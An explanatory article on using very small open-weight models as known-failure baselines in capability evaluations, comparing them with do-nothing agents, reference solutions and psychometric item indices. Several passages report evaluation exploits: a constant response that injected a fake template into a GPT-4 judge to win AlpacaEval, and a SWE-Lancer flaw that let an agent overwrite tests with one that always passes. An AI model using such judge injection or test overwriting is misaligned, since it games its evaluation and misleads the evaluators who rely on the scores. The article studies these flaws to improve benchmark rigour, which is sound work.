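# Small open-weight models as known-failure baselines in capability evaluations

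## What is a known-failure baseline, and why use a very small open-weight model?

A known-failure baseline is a system that an evaluator tests after predicting that it will fail. In evaluations of language models, the baseline can be a very small model that runs on a laptop, with roughly 0.1 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If it fails and a much stronger model succeeds, the test can produce both passes and failures. If it succeeds, the task may be easier than its designers thought, or the scoring may reward something other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

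"Known-failure baseline" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. Evaluators who use something similar call it a floor model, a weak baseline or a negative control, and many do not name it.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do or whether its safeguards hold. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes evaluations as structured tests of model capabilities in a given domain.

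### From a task to a score

One complete example of a known-failure baseline comes from a small coding evaluation in *Local models are not there (yet)* (Couch, 2025), which uses a routine programming task. A file in a software project contains a few lines that strip a header from a document, and the prompt asks the model to move those lines into a helper function. The prompt does not name the file, so the model has to search the project for the lines, open the file, write the new function and replace the old lines with a call to it.

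A language model only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, which evaluators call the harness. Couch's harness copies the project into a temporary directory, builds the prompt, gives the model tools for searching and editing, and runs the model's tool calls until it finishes. These choices affect the result so much that *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a test of agents on bioinformatics work, treats each score as the joint performance of a model and its harness.

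The scorer turns the outcome into a pass, a fail or a number. It can be a program, another model or a person. Couch's scorer is a program that first checks whether the agent edited the relevant file, and fails the run if it didn't. It then moves the edited code into a fresh copy of the project and runs the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. The first check is needed because a refactor should leave behaviour unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass the unit tests.

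Couch ran nine models ten times each, for a total of about $22. The three strongest commercial models almost always succeeded. Three open models that he could run on his laptop never did: Mistral 3.1 24B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 14B ("24B" means 24 billion parameters). They scored at the floor, the score a system would get without the tested ability. The floor is zero on many agent tasks and the guessing rate on multiple-choice questions, which is 25% with four options.

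### The prediction

Couch expected this before he ran the evaluation. He had been advising users of coding assistants not to use local models, and he built the evaluation to demonstrate the problems. However, his aim was to give practical advice, and his local models are several times larger than a very small model.

Many results tables include weak models that are not known-failure baselines. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, lists a Qwen model with half a billion parameters along with DeepSeek V3, which has 685 billion. The small model widens the sample, but no claim made beforehand depends on its score. Including an old model can also extend the range of a scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, because ordinary benchmarks give no meaningful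 comparison between models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1.

A weak model becomes a known-failure baseline when evaluators record a prediction of how badly it will do and commit to investigating if that prediction proves wrong. A usable prediction names the model, the tasks and a limit, for example, that a 0.6-billion-parameter model will pass no more than one task in fifty. This would fit evaluators' existing practice of preregistration, in which they agree on their approach and objectives before collecting data. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, counts preregistration as best practice.

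The commitment to investigate matters because a surprising score is easy to set aside. Couch also ran Qwen 3 Coder 30B, which passed seven times out of ten. He then left it out of the comparison after realising that it would fit on his laptop only if he compressed it so much that it performed badly. The reason is fair, and he reports the score openly. But he applied the size limit after seeing the result, and his main finding, that no model he could run on his laptop ever completed the task, depends on that limit.

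### Why a very small open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The downloaded file does not change, but a company can alter or withdraw a model that it hosts, and a later run may then differ from an earlier one for reasons the evaluator cannot see. To guard against this, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of language models as graders, identifies the weights of three models in its analysis plan by digest, a fingerprint computed from the file. One of the three is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the study labels weak. The experimenters checked the fingerprints on every machine. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), a study of electronic circuits designed by language models, lacks such control over its stronger model. It puts that model in an appendix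 and bases no claims on it because outsiders cannot reproduce the runs.

Small models are also very cheap to run. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models and GPT-5 on thirty tool-use tasks. A run of the smallest model, FunctionGemma with 0.27 billion parameters, cost $0.00006 and took 0.4 seconds, compared with $0.02 and 24 seconds for GPT-5. The small model's 750 runs therefore cost less than five cents, while 750 runs of GPT-5 would cost about $15. Some of the saving probably comes from the small model giving up early, which uses little computing time. Still, an evaluator can afford to repeat a five-cent check after every change to the harness. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, uses much larger open-weight models for a similar reason: evaluators can host them and afford to rerun them with each new release. Its sweep of three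 models, with five attempts at each of forty tasks, cost $5.14.

Other people can also repeat the run, including a sceptical reader with a laptop and no budget for commercial models. Running the model locally also helps keep test questions private, which NAAIMES recommends as a defence against contamination, where the test appears in a model's training data. An evaluator can try out the whole pipeline without sending the questions to an outside company.

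A weak model also tests how the parser, tools and scorer used for stronger models handle malformed tool calls, half-finished edits and premature claims of success. In Couch's runs, GPT-OSS 20B got the format of its tool arguments wrong and gave up. Mistral 3.1 24B described the refactor correctly but never called the tools. Qwen 3 14B wrote the helper function and declared success without connecting it to the original code. Output like Qwen's is a good test of a scorer because an unused function breaks nothing, so the unit tests alone would probably have passed it.

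*Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* shows how a strong model can leave part of a pipeline almost unused. The paper's software repairs faulty circuit designs before simulating them. The weaker model, GPT-4o mini, triggered the repair steps on 67 of 150 circuits, and the stronger model triggered them on 3 of 150. The paper also examines circuits that simulate without errors despite a broken structure, but the stronger model produced none because all its circuits were structurally valid. An evaluator who had tested only the stronger model would have learned almost nothing about whether the repair code works.

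Using very small models also has drawbacks. They usually accept less text at once than large ones, and agent tasks consume a lot of it. Two of Couch's GPT-4.1 runs took in about 364,000 and 721,000 tokens (fragments of words) in total. Small models also handle tools badly. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five harnesses on models from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. At the smallest size, the longest streak of identical tool calls in the median trial was 272 under one harness and 21 under another. The model got stuck under both, but how badly depended on the harness software, not on the model's abilities.

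Models also differ in how they were trained, not just in how much. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model scored below the 8-billion-parameter one at every level of their benchmark, so parameter count is a poor guide to ability even within one family. A zero may therefore come from an unfamiliar tool format or an overfull context, even when the benchmark is meant to test something else. NAAIMES also warns that evaluators who run models themselves may degrade them through compression, software bugs or a wrongly configured chat template.

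### Four possible outcomes

An evaluator who runs the baseline and a strong model on the same tasks can get four combinations of results. AgentFloor contains an example of each, because its tasks rise through six tiers, from following instructions without tools to long-range planning under constraints. Karmakar and Chatterjee built it to find out where small models can replace large ones, so the interpretations in the second column are not theirs.

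| Outcome | First reading | Instance from Karmakar and Chatterjee |
|---|---|---|
| Small fails, strong passes | The test can register both results, as predicted. | Single tool call: FunctionGemma 0.27B 0%, GPT-5 98% |
| Both fail | The tasks are too hard for both, or a fault in the set-up stops every model. | Long-range planning: FunctionGemma 0.27B 0%, GPT-5 10% |
| Both pass | The tasks are too easy to separate the two, or the scorer accepts too much. | Instructions without tools: Qwen3 0.6B 80%, GPT-5 80% |
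| Small passes, strong fails | Suspect the scorer, the harness or the strong model's settings. | One incident summary: Granite 4 3B passes, GPT-5 fails all nine runs |

A table of scores doesn't show whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because the evaluation was broken. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), a step that builds a software container failed in all 33 baseline trials that reached it because the evaluation machine lacked a system feature that the container software needs. No model could have succeeded, and the authors warn that others may mistake such harness failures for model failures. Although a second failing model would not have exposed the fault, a reference solution already known to be correct would have failed at the same step and shown that the problem was in the machine.

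A pass can mislead in a similar way. The scorer in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* checks a document's structure and looks for expected strings, but not where the citations came from. A fluent document with invented references can therefore get full marks, so the paper interprets a high score as conformity to the specification, not as correct work.

The last row of the table is open to dispute. GPT-5 summarised the incident in technical vocabulary that a keyword matcher did not recognise, and it did not revise its answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee conclude that the harness did not cause the failure, since other models passed the same task under it. But their own diagnosis suggests that the scorer was at fault. A matcher that rejects sound paraphrases favours models that stay close to the original wording, so a smaller model's success does not show that the scorer is reliable.

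### Published reasons

Authors rarely explain in print why they included a weak model, and the clearest explanations concern models above the very small range. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It describes a system that certifies physical designs proposed by a language model, and includes a "capability-floor probe" that runs Llama 3.1 8B locally on a set of impossible goals. The model never completed a case, so it never obtained a false certificate, and the paper acknowledges that safety held for a trivial reason. The probe's stated purpose was to examine how the certification system behaves when the proposer is very weak, not to check whether the benchmark could tell success from failure.

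*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) has nearly the opposite aim. It includes Qwen3.5 9B to show that its benchmark is informative for small open-weight models, meaning that they do not all score at the floor. With tools, the model scored 0.248 on a measure of factual agreement, compared with 0.337 for OpenAI's o3-deep-research. The paper also notes that the 9B model scored higher with tools than without them (0.228), but the difference of 0.020 is smaller than its stated minimum detectable effect of 0.037.

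Small open-weight models are also convenient. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) tested agents that repair inaccessible web pages, using six open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The authors prioritized availability and speed on their hardware over expected capability. They also chose models from different developers so that a failure common to all six would be hard to blame on one company's model. The same argument would support using two or three known-failure baselines from different families.

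Some papers draw a similar inference only after seeing the results. *UQ* (2025) collects questions that nobody has yet answered and checks each model's answers in three stages. Weaker models tended to fail at earlier stages, and the paper interprets the spread of failures across the stages as a sign that the checks are well calibrated. These weaker models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are far from small. FunctionGemma is as small as a known-failure baseline could reasonably be, and it scored zero at every level of AgentFloor, but Karmakar and Chatterjee mention it in their results only as the "corpus floor".

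No standard requires evaluators to run a known-failure baseline. In announcing its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST described the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, and said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The Frontier Model Forum asks for appropriate controls and baselines in general terms. NAAIMES is more specific, advising evaluators to consider human or AI baselines for comparison, start with small trial runs, and avoid benchmarks that are too easy or too hard to separate models. Its recommended practices do not include running a model that is expected to fail.

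## How does a small model differ from random guessing, do-nothing agents and reference solutions?

Evaluators have several simpler ways to check that a test fails the systems it should fail. They can calculate what guessing would score, give the same answer to every question, run an agent that does nothing, withhold the data a question depends on, or submit a solution they know is wrong. These are all negative controls, or runs where the tested ability is absent and the score should be at the floor. A reference solution is a positive control, which should pass because evaluators know it is correct.

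A small model can also serve as a negative control, but a less certain one than a do-nothing agent. An agent that does nothing lacks the ability being tested, so if it passes, the task or the scorer is faulty. The evaluator has only predicted that a small model lacks the ability, so a pass could mean that the benchmark is faulty or that the prediction was wrong. Someone has to read the model's attempts to find out which.

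The table applies each control to Couch's refactoring task, where an agent has to move a few lines of code into a helper function.

| Control | On the refactoring task | Result that signals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Edit lines at random | Pass: almost impossible here, but common on multiple-choice tests |
| Constant answer | Submit the same stock edit for every task | Pass: the scorer accepts generic output |
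| Do-nothing agent | Return the project unchanged | Pass: the scorer does not check that anything changed |
| Missing input | Give the model the prompt without the project files | Pass: the model has memorised the code |
| Wrong solution | Write a helper function that drops one of the original lines | Pass: the unit tests are too weak |
| Reference solution | Apply a refactor that a programmer has finished and checked | Fail: the tests, the scorer or the machine is broken |
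| Small model | Give a 0.6-billion-parameter model the prompt and the tools | Pass: the benchmark is faulty or the prediction was wrong |

### Guessing and constant answers

On a multiple-choice test with n questions, where each guess is right with probability p, random guessing gets np answers correct on average, with a standard error of √(np(1−p)). For 100 questions with four options each, the expected score is 25 and the standard error is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. Roughly 95% of guessers will score within two standard errors of 25, or about 17 to 34.

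A small model that scores 32 on such a test has therefore not shown that it knows anything. More questions narrow the range of scores that guessing produces, so on a test with 1,000 questions, most guessers score between 22% and 28%. Testing more models makes a lucky high score more likely. A single guesser has about a 3% chance of getting 34 or more out of 100, but with ten guessers there is about a 25% chance that at least one of them does.

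Real models, however, don't guess uniformly at random. A model that always picks option A scores exactly the share of questions whose answer is A. A model will score below the guessing rate if the parser can't read its answers.

When some answers are more common than others, a constant answer beats guessing. If 80% of the patients in a dataset are healthy, a program that answers "healthy" every time scores 80%, while a coin flip scores 50%. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, call this kind of program a trivial predictor, and intend it to represent the worst performance that any predictive model should achieve. They use it as the zero point of a scale:

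(score − trivial score) / (strong method's score − trivial score)

The scale was developed to compare simple statistical methods with published deep-learning models, but it works equally well for a small language model. Suppose the constant answer scores 80%, the small model 82% and the strong model 90%. The small model's improvement over the constant answer is only a fifth of the strong model's.

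Constant answers can also test a scorer that grades free text. In the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares a system's responses with those of a reference model on 805 instructions. Its main measure is the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons a system wins after an adjustment for the judge's preference for longer answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models" that returned the same text for every instruction. One reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, when the best verified result from a real model was 57.5%.

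That text imitated the template in which the judge, a version of GPT-4, received the two responses. It told the judge to ignore the real outputs, then supplied a fake instruction to output nothing, along with two empty responses. When the responses were identical, the judge tended to choose the one listed first, and the attackers had arranged the labels so that this choice counted as a win for them. The text alone had a win rate of 76.8%, and adding a prefix found by automated search raised it to 86.5%.

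The result covers one generation of judges and does not show how a current judge would respond. But it does show that the choice of constant strongly affects whether a test exposes a judge's weakness. Zheng and colleagues first tried constants containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating, and these won less than 1% of the time. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the judge was sound. A small model would not have exposed the weakness either, since it is very unlikely to produce a text that exploits it by accident.

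### Agents that do nothing

τ-bench (tau-bench) tests customer-service agents. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools that look up and change records in a database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

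This was possible because some of the customers' requests are impossible by design, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking, finds the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. The scorer compares the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, checks that the agent's replies contain required text. When such a task requires no text, a reasoned refusal gets the same score as no reply at all.

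Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs all the data in the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the required text is sometimes as short as "4", and a large enough dump is bound to contain that.

A do-nothing agent also gets the same result on every attempt. One τ-bench metric is the chance that an agent passes a task on all k attempts, which can only stay level or fall as k rises. The do-nothing agent's score stays at 38% for any k, so requiring more consecutive passes makes it look better relative to a real agent.

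*TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, lists GPT-4.1 at 16% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. Both scores are less than half the 38% that an agent that never responded would get under the scoring that Zhu and colleagues tested. A reader who assumed a floor of zero would mistake them for signs of a little ability. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 must have failed many tasks that inaction passes, presumably by making changes they should have refused to make.

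On this benchmark, a small model that stalls before calling a tool could score close to 38% without showing any skill, while one that makes changes the policy forbids could score close to zero. Either score is hard to interpret until someone has run the do-nothing agent, which few benchmark developers do. Of the ten agentic benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, nine had published no result for a trivial agent.

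Several groups have revised τ-bench since its release, mostly to fix other problems. *SABER* (2025) describes contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and vague instructions in the retail ones, such as a request to pay by credit card from a customer with several cards on file. It corrects these in a released version called τ-Bench Verified, which keeps the original task coverage, so the impossible requests probably remain. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on the Princeton site, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Its companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, offers the other 26 as a cleaner set. Its reasons for excluding tasks include wrong answer keys, conflicts with the policy and ambiguous descriptions, but not that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

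The successors to τ-bench may do more to stop a do-nothing agent from passing. Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, introduced τ²-bench in June 2025. Inspect Evals' reimplementation, *Tau2*, requires an airline agent to make the correct tool calls and to meet plain-language goals, which a grading model checks. A do-nothing agent should fail any task that requires a lookup or an explanation. It could still pass a task that requires no tool call and whose only goal is that the agent should not cancel the booking. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, from March 2026, adds fixes contributed by users. No one seems to have published a rerun of the do-nothing agent on either successor, so whether it still passes is unknown.

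A score of zero for a do-nothing agent rules out only one kind of fault. In an example report that Zhu and colleagues wrote for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, the do-nothing agent scores 0%, which they take as confirmation that the scoring code is rigorous. But the same report gives an error rate of about 12% for the benchmark's reference queries, and a do-nothing agent could not have revealed those errors.

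### Withholding the input

Some questions come with data that the model is supposed to analyse. An evaluator can check whether the answer depends on that data by removing the data and running the model again. Earlier researchers did this with simpler tests and found that models could often answer questions about a passage or an image without being given it.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applied the idea to agents that analyse biological data. It used 18 questions about single-cell datasets, which record gene activity in individual cells. Agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. In one run, the correct answer was a gene that Zhang and Li had deleted from the dataset. The agent noticed that the gene was missing, gave it as the answer anyway because it was the only option left, and received full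 marks.

A comparison of averages can't show which correct answers came from the data, so Zhang and Li also made versions of each dataset in which the evidence was reversed to support a different answer. They counted an answer as grounded only if it was correct on the original data, changed to match the reversed data, and either changed or came with a warning when the evidence was missing. By that standard, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 95% to 41%. The sample was only eighteen questions, each answerable from a single statistic, so the exact figures may not carry over to other benchmarks.

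The evaluator has to run this control on the strong model. A small model knows less biology, so it may fail these questions with or without the data. If it fails and the strong model passes, the result looks like the predicted gap in analytical skill, but the strong model may just have remembered more biology. The evaluator can distinguish these explanations only by withholding the data from the strong model.

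Some benchmarks now include this control. The banking tasks in Inspect Evals' version of τ²-bench depend on a large collection of company documents, and one setting runs the agent without access to them.

### Wrong solutions and reference solutions

The controls described so far involve little or no work on the task. A deliberately wrong solution is much closer to a correct one, so it tests whether the scorer can tell the two apart.

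*ProductWebBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to modify or build websites, and checks both the requested work and whether the rest of the site still functions. For each task, the designers wrote a reference solution and one or more plausible wrong ones. A wrong solution might contain a button that looks right but does nothing when clicked, a layout that overflows at one screen size, or an edit that removes an existing page. The designers admitted a task only if the reference passed every check and the wrong solutions failed. Before they judged any model, all 479 reference solutions in their pool of validated tasks had passed and all 479 wrong ones had failed.

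A perfect record is expected, because the designers made this a condition of entry. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a property of the pool, not an estimate of the scorer's accuracy on unseen work. The result does show that low scores can't be blamed on impossible tasks, and that the checks reject the errors the designers had in mind. The best model completed only 3.5% of tasks, so the models' own results could hardly have shown that the tasks were solvable.

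Wu and colleagues also checked what an agent would score by leaving the website alone. None of the 234 original sites they could run this way passed every check, although one passed 17 out of 19. A do-nothing agent therefore scores zero on whole tasks completed. But evaluators who report the share of checks passed, as Wu and colleagues also do, can't assume a floor of zero, because an untouched site can pass some checks.

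A reference solution can reveal errors in the answer key as well as in the scorer. Zhang and Li began with 22 questions that they could answer by calculating a statistic from the data, but dropped four because the data did not support the benchmark's official answers. A small model's failure on one of those four would have matched the evaluator's prediction, even though a strong model would also have been marked wrong for analysing the data correctly.

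A reference solution shows only that the scorer accepts one correct answer. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, where a question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. One valid query returns every country tied for smallest, and another returns just one of them. If there is a tie, the scorer accepts only the query that matches the reference. Reference solutions may also bypass the harness. If an evaluator copies a finished patch into the project and it passes, this shows that the scorer works, but not that an agent could have made the same edit with the tools provided.

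### Why a negative control needs a positive one

Laboratories face the same problem when they test samples. Suppose a technician checks water for a bacterium with a reagent that changes colour when the bacterium is present. The technician also tests sterile water. If it changes colour, something is contaminated and the other positive results are suspect. If it stays clear, either the test is working or the reagent has expired and would stay clear whatever was in the water. To rule out an expired reagent, the technician tests another sample to which they have added the bacterium. The other results are informative only if the sterile water stays clear and the sample with the added bacterium changes colour.

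When a small model scores zero, the result matches the evaluator's prediction, but a harness that crashes on every task would produce the same score.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) expresses the value of a convincing result as a likelihood ratio. For a benchmark, this is the probability that a correct solution passes divided by the probability that a wrong one passes. Positive controls estimate the first probability, and negative controls estimate the second. If a scorer passes 90% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones, the ratio is 30, so a pass is strong evidence of success. For a fail, the ratio is the probability that a wrong solution fails (97%) divided by the probability that a correct one fails (10%), or 9.7. If the harness is broken and everything fails, both probabilities are 100% and the ratio is 1, so a fail is not evidence that the solution is wrong.

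Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that a genuine success nearly always looks convincing, so the main danger is that failures do too. They acknowledge that this is an approximation. It is a poor one for many agent benchmarks, where a correct solution may have no way to pass. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had broken because the live websites they relied on had changed. This lowered one leading agent's measured performance by 28 percentage points. A small model would have failed all 13 tasks as predicted, giving the evaluator no reason to look further. A reference solution that passed when the benchmark was released would have exposed the problem only if someone had run it again after the websites changed.

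The strong model in the basic comparison is a kind of positive control, but the evaluator can't be sure beforehand that it will pass. A reference solution is more dependable, particularly if it runs through the same tools the models use.

### What a small model adds and what it misses

Unlike the other controls, a small model makes real attempts at the task through the real harness, including malformed tool calls and premature claims of success like those in Couch's runs. With some randomness in its output, it can also fail differently each time, whereas a do-nothing agent always behaves the same way.

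A small model also makes mistakes that nobody planned. In ProductWebBench, the people who wrote the wrong solutions knew what the checks were for, so those solutions represent mistakes that the designers could foresee. An evaluator who collects a few hundred attempts from a small model and reads the ones that pass may find errors that the scorer was not built to catch.

Even so, many of a small model's attempts are too poor to test a scorer closely. Wu and colleagues looked at runs in which an agent modified an existing site and passed every check on the requested work. In 28.2% of those runs, the agent failed a check on the rest of the site. If a model never completes the requested work, its failures can't show whether the scorer would notice this kind of damage. The designers' wrong solutions can show this because they get most of the task right.

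A small model may also miss shortcuts, sometimes because it takes unnecessary actions. On the impossible airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. A small model that cancels a ticket against the rules fails a task it could have passed by doing nothing. If the model scored 5%, an evaluator would conclude that the floor was low, even though an agent that does nothing scores 38%.

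Other shortcuts take skill to exploit. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests but not from overwriting them, so an agent could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. A very small model is unlikely to work this out, and its failure would not show whether a stronger model might. Evaluators have to look for such a flaw themselves or write an agent that exploits it.

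It therefore makes sense to run the simpler controls first, since they take almost no compute and give the evaluator a floor to use when predicting the small model's results. On the original airline tasks, the do-nothing agent passed 19 of 50 (38%). The evaluator could report the small model's results on those 19 separately and predict that it will fail nearly all of the other 31.

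## What does the gap between a failing and a passing model say about a benchmark?

Psychologists often test a new questionnaire on groups they already know to be different, a method called known-groups validation. For example, a scale of religious attitudes should give regular churchgoers higher scores than people who never attend. If both groups score alike, the scale is probably not measuring what its designers intended. A known-failure baseline applies the same check to a benchmark. The evaluator has good reason to think that a 0.6-billion-parameter model is much weaker than a leading commercial one, so similar scores would need explaining.

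The evaluator's reason has to come from outside the benchmark. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a typical criterion-oriented study, in which an investigator gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of the same people, and calculates how well the two agree. Construct validity is harder to establish because it concerns tests of something nobody can observe directly, such as an attitude or a reasoning ability. Most capability benchmarks are tests of this kind. An evaluator can't directly measure a model's reasoning ability and has only its scores on other benchmarks and some facts about how its developers built it.

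Parameter count is one such fact, but it can mislead, as the Ministral models on AgentFloor showed. *Benchmark²* (2026), a study of how well 15 benchmarks separate 11 open-weight models, contains a starker case, in which a small model outscored an older, larger one from the same developer. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3 1.7B scored 28.9% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 8.1%.

A known-failure baseline reduces this risk because the two models differ so much. But a large difference is easy to detect, so a benchmark can detect it and still be useless for comparing models that are closer in capability.

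### The discrimination index

Exam designers use the same reasoning to check individual questions. They take the test takers with the highest and lowest scores, often about a quarter of the total at each end, and calculate

D = p_U − p_L

where p_U is the share of the upper group that answers the question correctly and p_L is the share of the lower group that does. If D is 1, everyone in the upper group was right and everyone in the lower group was wrong. If D is 0, the question doesn't separate the groups. A negative value means that the weaker group did better, which often points to a wrong answer key or a misleading question.

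Johnson (1951), in *Notes on a Suggested Index of Item Validity*, called this the U-L index, for "upper minus lower". Guilford, in *The Phi Coefficient and Chi Square as Indices of Item Validity*, had already calculated a correlation from the same two proportions. Subtraction is simpler, but its results depend on how hard a question is and how easy it is to guess. If only 10% of the upper group can answer a question, D can't exceed 0.10. On a question with four options, a lower group that guesses will get about 25% right, so D will rarely be much above 0.75. Johnson (1947), in *An Index of Item Validity Providing a Correction for Chance Success*, had proposed an index to try to make such questions comparable.

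For a benchmark, the small model can serve as the lower group and a strong model as the upper group. With one attempt per task, D is 1, 0 or −1 for each task, and its average over all tasks is the difference between the two models' scores.

Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks. A small model passes 2 of them, strong model A passes 60 and strong model B passes 55. The gap between A and the small model is 58 points, so the average D is 0.58. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap between two pass rates p₁ and p₂ on n tasks is

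√(p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n)

For A and the small model, the standard error of the difference is √(0.60×0.40/100 + 0.02×0.98/100), or about 5 points. The gap is more than eleven times as large, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The evaluator could have used far fewer tasks. If A had passed six tasks out of ten and the small model none, chance would still be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.01 on Fisher's exact test).

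The standard error of the gap between A and B is about 7 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap itself. The 95% confidence interval runs from B being 9 points ahead to A being 19 points ahead. If both pass rates stayed the same, the gap would reach two standard errors at about 780 tasks.

Because both models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can measure the gap more precisely by comparing them task by task. If A and B both pass 50 tasks, A alone passes 10 and B alone passes 5, the standard error of the gap falls to just under 4 points, which is still too large to show that A is better. Even if A passes every task that B passes and five more, two equally good models that differ on five tasks would split them five to nil by chance one time in sixteen.

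The benchmark in this example therefore separates the small model from A easily but doesn't separate A from B. At least 58 of its tasks have a D of 1, the highest possible value, when the small model is the lower group. Exam designers avoid such inflated values by drawing both groups from the people they wrote the exam for. Using a very small model to check a benchmark for frontier models is like adding six-year-olds to the lower group for a law exam, which would give a high D to nearly every question a lawyer can answer.

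### What a response reveals about ability

Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, describes the test taker and the task separately. In its two-parameter model, the probability that a model passes a task is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here exp is the exponential function and θ (theta) is the model's ability. The task's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability, and a model whose ability equals b passes half the time. The task's discrimination, a, is a positive number that sets how steeply the probability of passing rises with ability near b.

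Testing one failing model and one passing model reveals very little about a task's discrimination, a. Take a task with difficulty b = 1, a small model with ability θ = −3 and a strong one with θ = 5. If a is 1.5, the small model has a 0.2% chance of passing and the strong one has a 99.8% chance. If a is 5, the chances are practically 0% and 100%, so the results would not distinguish the two tasks. But for two models with abilities of 0.9 and 1.1, the pass rates would be 46% and 54% on the first task, and 38% and 62% on the second. The second task is much better for comparing similar models, but the known-failure baseline doesn't show this.

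Estimating a takes results from many models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then used it to choose questions suited to each new model, on the principle that a question is most useful when the outcome is uncertain. The formal measure of this is Fisher information, which for one response is

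I = a²P(1 − P)

The higher it is, the more precisely a response pins down the model's ability. It peaks at a²/4, when ability and difficulty are equal.

For a task with a = 1.5 and b = 2, a response from a model with ability θ = 2 gives the maximum information, about 0.56. A small model with θ = −3 has a pass probability of 1/(1 + exp(7.5)), or about 0.00055, and its response gives about 0.0012, roughly 1/450 as much. The same ratio holds for information about the task's difficulty, because P depends on θ and b only through their difference.

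The ratio is less extreme for a, the steepness of the curve. A perfectly matched model passes half the time however steep the curve is, so its result gives no information about a. If b is known, the most useful models for estimating a are those that should pass about 8% or 92% of the time. The small model's response gives about a fourteenth as much information as a response from one of those models. To measure how finely a task discriminates, an evaluator therefore needs models that are fairly close to its difficulty on either side.

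Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. As the simulated model improved over 50 checkpoints, the most informative questions shifted from very easy to very hard. An evaluator should therefore use easy questions to measure how good a small model is.

However, Fisher information assumes that the two-parameter model is correct, while an evaluator runs a known-failure baseline to find out whether something is wrong. If the small model fails the task above, as expected, the evaluator learns almost nothing, but a pass should happen only about once in 1,800 attempts. On 100 independent tasks of that difficulty, the chance of two or more passes is about 0.15%, so two passes would be a strong reason to read the small model's attempts.

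### How a failing model changes a discriminability score

Evaluators sometimes summarise how well a benchmark separates models in a single number. *Benchmark²* defines a Discriminability Score as

DS = (σ / s̄) × √q

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores, s̄ is their mean, and q is the share of pairs of models whose scores differ by more than 0.02. The authors regard values above 0.4 as good and values below 0.2 as minimal.

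The paper does not specify whether the standard deviation in its formula divides by the number of models or by one less than that number, but its published results fit only the first option. For AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, dividing by the number of models gives the published score of 0.74, while dividing by one less gives 0.77.

Suppose four strong models score 0.60, 0.61, 0.615 and 0.64, and we add a small model that scores 0.02 to see how a known-failure baseline affects this measure. These scores are invented, but the calculation follows the paper's convention.

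| | Four strong models | With the small model added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.616 | 0.497 |
| Standard deviation | 0.015 | 0.239 |
| Pairs more than 0.02 apart | 3 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| Discriminability Score | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The benchmark goes from far below the paper's "minimal" level to its "good" level, although the four strong models' scores have not changed. (Dividing by one less gives 0.02 and 0.45, so the choice of convention doesn't matter here.) A second small model with a score of 0.02 would raise the result to 0.58, higher than the published scores of 12 of the paper's 15 benchmarks.

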